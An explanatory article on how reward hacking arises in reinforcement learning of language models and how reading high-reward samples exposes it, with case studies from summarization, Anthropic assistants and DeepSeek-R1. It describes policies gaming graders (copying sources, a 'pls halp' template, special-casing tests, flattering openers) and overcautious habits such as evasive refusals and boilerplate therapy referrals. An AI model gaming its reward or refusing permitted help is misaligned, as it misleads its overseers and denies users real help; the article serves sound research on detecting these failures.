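# Reward hacks in language-model training found by reading high-reward samples

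## Rewards, graders and the outputs that score highest

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own graded attempts. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then learns to imitate good answers in a second stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually comes after both. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write the good answers in advance, so the model can become better than the examples it imitated. But if bad answers can earn high scores, training tends to produce them, and the people running it often learn of this by reading the highest-scoring outputs.

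### One round of training

The policy is the model being trained. In each round, it receives a batch of prompts and writes one or more complete outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt. When the policy works as an agent, searching the web or editing files, a rollout is its full sequence of actions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats one prompt plus one completion as the whole episode, with a single reward for the entire answer. A high reward therefore strengthens everything in the answer, including a flattering first line as well as sound reasoning.

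The grader is whatever assigns the reward. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, then compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. As Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains, it samples a group of completions, scores each one, and computes an advantage for completion $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the best answer has an advantage of roughly +1.6 and the worst roughly −1.2. The update makes the tokens of the best answer more probable and those of the worst less probable. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, calls this advantage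 collapse.

With nothing to hold it back, this loop can carry the policy into strange text that happens to score well. Most set-ups therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, wrote the full reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

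$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the grader's score, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to the output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The logarithm's average over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used the term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the grader was trained on.

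A habit can survive the KL penalty if it raises the grader's score by more than the penalty subtracts. Suppose the reference model opened one answer in a hundred with a compliment and the policy now always does. That habit adds log 100, about 4.6, to the KL term, so at a $\beta$ of 0.05 it lowers the reward by 0.23. If the grader adds 0.5 for the compliment, the habit still produces a net gain of 0.27.

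### Three kinds of grader

A reward model is a second neural network that learns from human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then trained the network to score the preferred summary higher, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Once trained, the network scores new summaries without a person present. This suits everyday requests such as advice on a difficult letter, which have no answer key but where people can say which of two replies they prefer. The comparisons are noisy all the same. In the summarization project, hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

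A language-model judge needs no such training. In OpenAI's developer documentation, a "model grader" is a separate model prompted to score the outputs of the model in training. The prompt often includes a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge scores one by one. For a reply to a customer's complaint, the criteria might be that the reply answers the complaint and states the refund terms correctly. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* suggests explicit rubrics for goals such as factual accuracy and compliance with a policy.

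The remaining kind of grader is a program that runs a fixed check. For a school arithmetic problem, it extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer; for a coding task, it runs tests. Practitioners call training with such a grader reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A polite tone doesn't raise the score, but Verma warns that the program may still check the wrong thing. Verma rates the gap between what the program checks and what the designer wants as low for exact-match mathematics, low to medium for code with tests, and high for filling in web forms, where a policy can collect points for intermediate steps and never submit the form.

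*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how all three kinds of grader lose information. A reward model reduces many different human judgments to one number, so an authoritative tone or neat formatting can earn reward by itself. A language-model judge passes on its own blind spots. A program that checks only final answers gives the same reward to a valid derivation and a lucky guess. Large systems often combine graders. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models on reward signals from a variety of sources, whose relative weights shape the models' behavior.

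### Proxy reward, reward hacking and exploits

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, which is distinct from the quality the designers intend. Wang and colleagues write the intended quality as $r^{\star}(x,y)$ and the proxy reward as $\tilde r(x,y)$, and call the difference between them the proxy gap. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended quality, or while harming it.

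Authors disagree about whether a reward hack must do harm. A formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which the survey cites, counts only cases where optimizing the proxy lowers expected true quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, requires only that the measured gain come from omissions or artifacts in the measure. The looser definition fits everyday cases better, since a stock phrase that earns reward may not make the answer worse. Neither definition requires the policy to intend the hack.

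An exploit is one particular way of reward hacking. For example, a policy might open every answer with praise because praise scores well, or it might special-case the tests, which means writing code that passes the tests used for grading but does not solve the general problem.

Reward hacking differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task. In what Lambert calls over-optimization, the model does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of quality. Scoring fresh prompts with the same grader therefore will not expose the problem, because the exploit earns its reward there too. According to Lambert, the training reward in such a run usually keeps rising while quality improves, peaks and then declines. The reward curve alone does not show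 when quality stops improving.

### What a team normally watches

Teams monitor a training run mainly through metrics aggregated over many outputs. For GRPO, Hugging Face's widely used training library logs the mean reward, the spread of rewards within groups, the KL divergence and the average completion length. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide for practitioners, von Csefalvay (2025) writes that reward climbing without limit suggests hacking, and that a KL divergence growing without bound means the policy is drifting too far from its starting point. Length is one of the earliest warnings, often changing hundreds of steps before more obvious failures, and von Csefalvay advises investigating whenever it moves more than 30% from its average before training.

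A win rate, which is measured outside the training loop, is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output. Stiennon and colleagues reported that people preferred their small model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. A win rate that isn't corrected for length can reflect length as well as quality. Their models had also learned to write longer summaries, and when the team controlled for length, the preference for these models over the human-written summaries dropped by about five points, though the largest model still won about 65% of comparisons.

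Benchmarks measure a model's accuracy on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Before a release, OpenAI also tries a candidate model on a small share of users and has experienced staff talk with it at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". These staff read outputs from their own conversations rather than outputs selected by reward.

An exploit can spread while most of these numbers look normal. In one of Verma's runs of a policy that answers questions by searching, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers, measured by a separate test, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A smaller drop would have been much harder to establish. Given the run-to-run variation Verma measured, showing a two-point difference takes about 99 training runs on each side of the comparison.

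KL divergence adds up every change in the policy's token probabilities, regardless of how the change affects meaning, and Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little increase in KL. Tracking length catches only exploits that change length. Even a good accuracy test shows only that answers got worse, not what the policy has started to do.

### Reading high-reward samples

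A high-reward sample is a rollout whose reward is among the highest in its batch or for its prompt. Reading these samples requires little more than a complete log. Verma recommends writing every rollout to a file with its full text, its total reward and the contribution of each part of the reward, because the total alone doesn't show which part the policy has learned to exploit. When there are too many rollouts to save them all, Verma accepts keeping only a sample of those from training. Random sampling will discard most of the highest-scoring rollouts, so a team should save those deliberately.

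The reader then sorts by reward. Sorting a whole batch is quick, but easy prompts tend to fill the top of the list. Sorting within each prompt avoids this, because any difference in reward then comes from the answers. Pass-or-fail graders make this harder because all passing answers tie, so the reader has to choose among them another way, such as by unusual length.

The next step is to read a few top-scoring rollouts at a time, alongside middling ones for the same prompt and ideally the reference model's answer. Without this comparison, a reader can easily mistake a habit the model already had for one it learned from the reward. When a feature keeps appearing, the reader gives it a name precise enough for a colleague to check, such as "ends by offering further help" rather than "sounds insincere".

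The team then measures how common the feature is, because people easily see patterns in ten examples. A text search or a second language model can mark the feature in every logged rollout, and the team compares its frequency in the top scorers with its frequency in the rest, and early in training with late. If the feature appears in 60% of the top scorers and 58% of the others, the grader is probably not rewarding it.

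The last step is to change the grader by adding a penalty, rewriting a line of the rubric, or rewarding secondary virtues only when the answer is correct. If the team has kept the old rollouts, it can rescore them under the new rule before paying for another run. *SearchArt* (2026), a report on training a search agent, describes most of this cycle. Its team built an automated system to inspect rollouts, compared the number and proportion of valid tool calls across categories of rollout, and found a pattern it named "over-searching". It then added a penalty for redundant and unproductive tool use. But the system concentrated on rollouts that ran out of room without a valid answer or ended in failure, so the case provides little evidence about whether the highest-scoring rollouts are the right ones to read.

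A repaired grader can fail in new ways. The *SearchArt* team kept separate sets of already-fixed failures, deliberate hacking attempts and normal rollouts to test changes to its judge. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that exploit reports include, among other things, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior persists after the loophole is closed.

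### How an exploit comes to light

Teams find exploits in five main ways. Some read the highest-scoring rollouts. Some see the reward curve jump and read the outputs to find out why. Some notice a recurring pattern during routine reading of outputs that weren't selected by score. Some count words or phrases and find one that is far more common than in the reference model's outputs. Others learn of the problem from users after release.

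Only selecting by score and reading after a jump in the reward give direct evidence for the value of reading top-scoring outputs, because in both cases someone used the reward to find the text that revealed the exploit. The link is a little looser after a jump, since the reader may look at typical outputs from the new stretch of training, but those outputs have just begun to score higher. General reading shows that a person can recognize the exploit on sight, but not whether the top scorers would have shown it sooner. Once a habit has reached nearly every output, a random sample shows it just as well. A word count can find an exploit that no reader noticed. A user's complaint establishes that the behavior was visible in finished answers, but the user never saw a reward, and the cause may lie in some other part of training.

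## Why exploits gather among the highest-scoring outputs

When a reader sorts rollouts by reward, the ones the grader scored too highly are concentrated near the top. This happens with any selection by an imperfect score, even if the policy isn't trying to cheat.

### Quality plus error

Write the proxy reward of an output as its true quality plus the grader's error:

$$\tilde r = r^{\star} + \varepsilon$$

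An output can receive a high score because it is good, because the grader overrated it, or both. Overrated outputs are therefore more common among the highest-scoring outputs than in the batch as a whole, even when the grader's errors average zero overall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect for a simple case. Suppose quality and error are independent, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected quality of an output with score $s$ is then

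$$\mathbb{E}[r^{\star} \mid \tilde r = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(r^{\star})}{\text{Var}(r^{\star}) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If quality and grader error have equal variance, an output that scores 3 gets, on average, 1.5 points from quality and 1.5 from error. With a better grader, whose errors have a quarter of that variance, the average is 2.4 points from quality and 0.6 from error.

The highest-scoring output tends to be overrated, an effect economists call the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The effect grows with the number of candidates. By a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), if error makes up half the variance of the scores, the top output of six is overrated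 by about 0.6 standard deviations and the top output of 1,000 by about 1.6. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that optimizing against a model can exploit its prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

An exploit is a grader error with a repeatable cause. For example, the grader might overrate every answer that opens with praise by roughly the same amount. Those answers rise in the ranking together, so a reader can notice what they share, and the policy can learn to produce more of them. If the grader overrated each output for a different accidental reason, the top outputs would share no error for a reader to notice or the policy to learn.

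### A worked example

Suppose a batch holds 1,000 outputs, and 10 of them contain an exploit that adds 3 points to the score. Apart from that bonus, all scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Score above | Ordinary outputs expected | Outputs with the exploit expected | Share with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (whole batch) | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 27% |
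| 3 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 98% |

About six outputs score above 3, and about five of them contain the exploit. Someone who read six random outputs instead would have a 6% chance of seeing it. The mean reward has moved by 0.03, about the size of the chance variation in the mean of 1,000 such scores, so nobody would spot the exploit on a reward curve.

The pattern holds more generally. If a share $p$ of outputs contains an exploit worth $b$ points, the odds that an output scoring $s$ contains it are

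$$\frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\,bs - b^2/2}$$

The odds that an output contains the exploit grow exponentially with its score, and they grow faster when the exploit adds more to the score. In the example, an output scoring exactly 2 has a 4% chance of containing the exploit, one scoring 3 has a 48% chance, and one scoring 4 has a 95% chance.

The example uses a generous value for the exploit's net gain, $b$, of three times the ordinary spread of scores. The gain would be smaller if the exploit also made the answer worse in ways the grader penalizes. Still, in tests of flattery, length and code, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found more exploits than genuine answers among responses with very high rewards.

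### Best-of-n sampling

Selecting outputs by score has the same effect without any training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference model generates $n$ outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A reader who sorts the rollouts for one prompt by score and opens the top one makes the same selection.

Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. For randomly drawn outputs, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of $n$ draws, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1 when $n$ is large. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at $n = 64$, about half of these winners come from the top 1% of scores. A fault in the grader that affects only that 1% would barely change its average accuracy, yet it could affect much of what the system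 returns.

The same density gives the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the reference model:

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 for $n = 4$, 3.17 for $n = 64$ and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. Even very hard selection shifts the output distribution only modestly by this measure.

Gao and colleagues credit the formula to Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, and researchers long treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model can produce just two outputs, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close when the $n$ outputs almost never include duplicates, as with long answers.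 They also proved that best-of-$n$ can win at most $n/(n+1)$ of its comparisons with the reference model, which is 80% for $n = 4$. When the same grader picks the outputs and judges the comparisons, the win rate can approach that ceiling whether quality or an exploit raised the scores.

### True quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimized a policy against each proxy by best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. As the proxy score rose, the gold score first rose and later fell.

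With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ captures the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, so the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, reached better gold scores. However, the set-up counts any habit that the gold model itself overrates as quality.

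*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still reports the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling. More preference data delays the fall, but the delay grows slowly as data is added. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, ten times as much data lets a policy usefully increase its KL divergence by only about 2.3 more units.

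Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the fall, because in the equation above, expected quality always rises with the score, though by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

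The distribution of a grader's errors also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider keeping only outputs that score above a rising threshold. If error is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, the average quality of the remaining outputs falls back to that of all outputs. If the tail is very light and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. But they expect real errors to depend on quality, which would violate the independence assumption behind the reassuring light-tailed result. Gui and colleagues show that if a grader's errors are largest for bad outputs, even normally distributed errors can make the top scorers worse than a random pick.

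Gui and colleagues rarely found such reversals with real graders. They combined 13 reward models with five tasks that have checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all came from one set of programming problems. With one of those six reward models, accuracy peaked when selecting the higher-scoring of two programs and was 5.9 points lower when selecting the highest-scoring of 32. These answers came from fixed models rather than from a policy in training against the grader, so training might well produce more failures. Even so, someone who reads the top scorers should expect many good answers, and a batch's best outputs can appear there alongside most of its exploits.

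### Errors among the best-scoring responses

In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask which of a grader's errors do the most damage in reinforcement learning. They start from the known result that, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the reward $\tilde r$ produces each output with its old probability multiplied by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

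They measure true quality by rank, so that the reference model's outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and assume that the grader's scores spread evenly too but may put outputs in the wrong order. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of outputs that the grader scores $u$. Their theorem has two parts. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, however badly the grader orders the outputs. The expected true quality, which in this set-up equals the win rate against the reference model, is

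$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

The exponential puts nearly all the weight on high scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%. A grader can therefore rank the bad answers in the wrong order with almost no effect. If it reverses the order of the top half, the win rate first rises as the penalty weakens, then falls back toward 50%. Reversing only the top tenth would leave the win rate near 90%, so the damage depends on how much of the top the grader gets wrong.

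Zhang and colleagues calculate that a grader that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly soon brings the policy close to the best achievable win rate. Their calculation assumes that the score depends only on quality, so a bad answer can reach the top only if every equally bad answer does too. This assumption fits real exploits poorly, because an exploit raises the scores of only the answers that contain it.

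Their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model against rubrics written by GPT-4.1. To improve a rubric, they scored a pool of strong answers, took the top two, and asked a language model what distinguished them. They used its reply to add or sharpen a criterion, then repeated the cycle. For one medical prompt, two excellent answers tied until the rubric gained a line requiring urgent imaging. On medical prompts, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model under the original rubrics and 34.4% under rubrics refined on several diverse pairs of strong answers. In longer runs, the win rate peaked early and then dropped quickly with the original rubrics, but declined much later with the refined ones.

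GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, and was deliberately chosen so that the final judge would agree with the source of the rubrics. Scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics based on expert judgment.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the graders directly. The original rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but on only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The second figure is below half partly because ties counted as errors, so it does not mean that the rubrics generally scored the worse answer higher. Refining the rubrics raised agreement on the stronger pairs to between 42% and 49%. This is good evidence that graders are least reliable near the top, and the refinement step is a kind of automated reading of top-scoring outputs. But it searched for merits that the rubrics had missed, not for tricks that they had over-rewarded.

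### Where sorting by score stops helping

Ties at the maximum score remove much of the benefit of reading the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose a test-running program passes 400 of 1,000 solutions, and 10 of the 400 special-case the tests. Six random picks from the 400 have a 14% chance of including an exploit, compared with 6% for six picks from the whole batch and near-certainty in the earlier example. The training algorithm can't distinguish between tied solutions either. When every rollout for a prompt scores 1, a team can add artificial zero-scoring rollouts to make the advantages non-zero again, but *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) explains that this adds no information about which successes were better. Rubric scores can also bunch at the top. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), the rate of exact ties rose from 2.80% to 7.73% during training, mostly at full credit.

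An exploit that earns a small bonus is also hard to see. If the exploit in the worked example adds half a point instead of 3, the expected number of outputs scoring above 2.5 is about six ordinary ones and 0.2 with the exploit, so someone who reads the top six will usually miss it. Training may still reinforce it, because the algorithm adds up a slight preference over many thousands of outputs. Under the weighting rule that Zhang and colleagues use, at $\beta = 0.1$ a half-point bonus multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^5$, or about 148, which would take it from 1% of outputs to 60%. To find a habit like this early, a team has to count features across a large number of outputs.

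Once an exploit has spread to nearly every output, reading at random finds it as easily as reading the highest-scoring outputs. Sorting by score can then mislead, because the exploit is about as common at the bottom of the list as at the top, and a reader who compares the two may conclude that the grader doesn't reward it. This is common in late checkpoints. In experiments with biases planted in the grader, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the exploit had often saturated the final checkpoint's outputs, where it is easy to detect. To find out when it began, a reader needs rollouts saved from earlier in the run, when it was still rare enough for sorting to pick it out.

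## Training reports from models rewarded by learned human preferences

A reward model can overrate text because its labelers did, or because the text is unlike anything the labelers saw. Two early OpenAI summarization projects each ran into a different one of these problems.

### Summaries copied from the source

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Paid labelers chose the best of four summaries, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. During training, the team kept collecting labels on GPT-2's latest summaries, up to 60,000 for each task, and retrained the reward model 19 times.

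Labelers preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts, a result Ziegler and colleagues call worrisome. When they measured how much of each summary came word for word from the source, they found that the policy was mostly copying whole sentences.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers preferred the policy to human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
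| Labelers preferred the source's first three sentences to human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Labelers preferred the source's first three sentences to the policy | 55% | 60% |
| How often the policy copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries by the policy, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |
| Accurate summaries by a model that had only imitated examples, out of 30 | 8 | 19 |

The policy copied selectively. It reused the first three words of the source in 28% of its Reddit summaries, but in only 0.2% of its summaries of posts that began with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". The model also skipped such openings before reinforcement learning, so this selectivity can't be attributed to the reward model.

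Copying the source text is an easy way to write an accurate summary. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences into false ones. But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed less than half the time.

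The reward model had therefore learned its labelers' preferences fairly well, and comparing its scores with more of their judgments would not have exposed the problem. ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, ranked the policy below the model that had only imitated examples. But ROUGE was not a reliable test for copying, since on news it ranked the first three sentences of the article above both models' summaries. An implausibly high win rate, followed by a count of copied sentences, revealed the copying. Ziegler and colleagues admit that they failed to detect and penalize it while collecting labels.

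### A reversed reward

Another of the project's tasks was to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever labelers liked least. Reversing only the reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

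This was a programming error rather than an exploit, since the policy maximized the reversed reward it was given. Still, anyone who had read a single output would have known something was wrong. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest letting any labeler halt a run, as a worker at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

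They also deliberately trained without the KL penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the grader. The policy answered one prompt with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and began its second answer to that prompt with the same words.

### A template ending in "pls halp"

In their follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, trained the labelers more closely, and checked whether the policy was just copying or writing longer summaries. They also deliberately over-optimized some policies by training them against an earlier version of their reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

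Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization. As the policies moved further from the reference model, labelers' preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the reference model. For a summary of about 50 tokens, the policy typically gave each token it wrote around 150 times the probability that the reference model did. One summary was of a Reddit user's complaint that a landlord would not fix a broken fridge. It began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then listed the harm "both financially and relationally", insulted the landlord, and ended "pls halp".

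The other seven follow nearly the same template, whether the post is about gymnastics, self-harm scars or a secretive girlfriend. All eight contain the triple question mark, the misspelled phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "dumbass". Five end in "pls halp" and the other three in close variants. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

The template may exaggerate something labelers really wanted. When they rated the team's properly trained models, coverage improved most, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary includes. Each over-optimized summary includes a problem, its consequences and a plea for advice.

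The samples illustrate a decline that the labelers' comparisons had measured, and the team may not have discovered it by reading them. Unlike the curve, the samples show the template, which a reader of three summaries could describe well enough to search for or penalize.

### Therapy for every complaint

A stock phrase is harder to recognize as an exploit when it is kind and sometimes appropriate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such a habit in chat assistants trained at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations they picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower.

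Bai and colleagues report that early in their project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. One such reply might not trouble a reader, since the advice suits some users. The problem was that the policies kept giving it. Bai and colleagues don't mention selecting outputs by reward, so the case is evidence for reading outputs in general.

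To explain the habit, Bai and colleagues compared the policy's scores with the scores of the replies they had trained the reward model on. On provocative prompts, the policy's scores were in the upper tail of that range, where the reward model had seen few examples. On requests for help, the scores were well within it. They concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. A policy can score very well on harmlessness with a reply like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than giving good help.

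The data collection made this worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues would have liked the assistant to explain why a request was harmful, or even to talk the person out of it, a skill they call "hostage negotiation".

The KL penalty did little to restrain the habit. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the total penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. On this reward model's scale, even a reply with a predicted 52.5% chance of being preferred would gain enough reward to offset the penalty.

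The team responded by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, which only partly solved the problem. Some of the published examples still show traces of the habit. The team planned to collect new data in which crowdworkers choose the best reply to a provocative prompt.

Bai and colleagues also tested a way to detect over-optimization without new human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores. The researchers warn that both reward models may share faults. If the crowdworkers' choices favored referrals to therapy throughout the data, both models would learn that preference, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

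Published samples can miss exploits too. For their sample collections, Bai and colleagues generated 17 answers to each prompt and printed the one with the median score, to avoid cherry-picking. These samples show the model's typical behavior, so they would reveal an exploit that had spread to most answers but would rarely include one confined to the few highest-scoring answers.

### "You are valid, valued, and cared for"

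Anthropic's next project replaced the crowdworkers' judgments of harmlessness with a language model's. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model read two replies and one of 16 written principles, then gave the probability that each reply was the less harmful one. One principle was to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The team trained its reward model on about 183,000 of these comparisons, along with 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.

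Policies that trained too long against this reward model became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added boilerplate comfort to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In one printed example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. Most of the reply is good. It firmly rejects the idea and explains why, but then adds irrelevant comfort, telling the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offering to listen if they want to talk.

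The problem was not obvious from average ratings. Crowdworkers rated the project's reinforcement-trained models significantly more harmless than both the imitation-trained versions and models trained on human harmlessness labels, but the rated models may not have been the over-trained checkpoints that produced the boilerplate.

*Constitutional AI* reports three changes that seemed to help. The team rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory replies. It used all 16 principles when labeling, which made the reward model more robust than using a single principle throughout. When the labeling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually ended up almost certain, so the team made the labels less extreme by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

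The arithmetic of reward-model training suggests why this might work. If a label gives one reply a probability $p$ of being better, the gap in scores that best fits that comparison is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A preference probability of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 points, and 60% corresponds to 0.4. Limiting the probabilities therefore limits how much one comparison can raise the score of an emphatically caring reply. Without the limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. The team judged all three changes by reading outputs and did not publish how often the boilerplate appeared before and after, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

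The same project showed how much a win rate depends on what raters are told. Anthropic's earlier assistants had often dodged sensitive questions with canned refusals. When the team told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, the harmlessness ratings of assistants trained on the older human labels fell late in training. The team suspects that these assistants were becoming increasingly evasive because the older labels had rewarded evasion. Under the earlier instructions, which asked for the more harmless reply, raters would probably have kept preferring the refusals.

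### DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward

More careful data collection does not remove the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. Programs checked the model's mathematics, code and logic, and reward models scored its answers to general requests. The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, had compared.

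The team guarded against two known biases. DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair four times with the answers in random order, in case it favored whichever came first. The team also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favor long ones. They discarded pairs without a clear difference in score.

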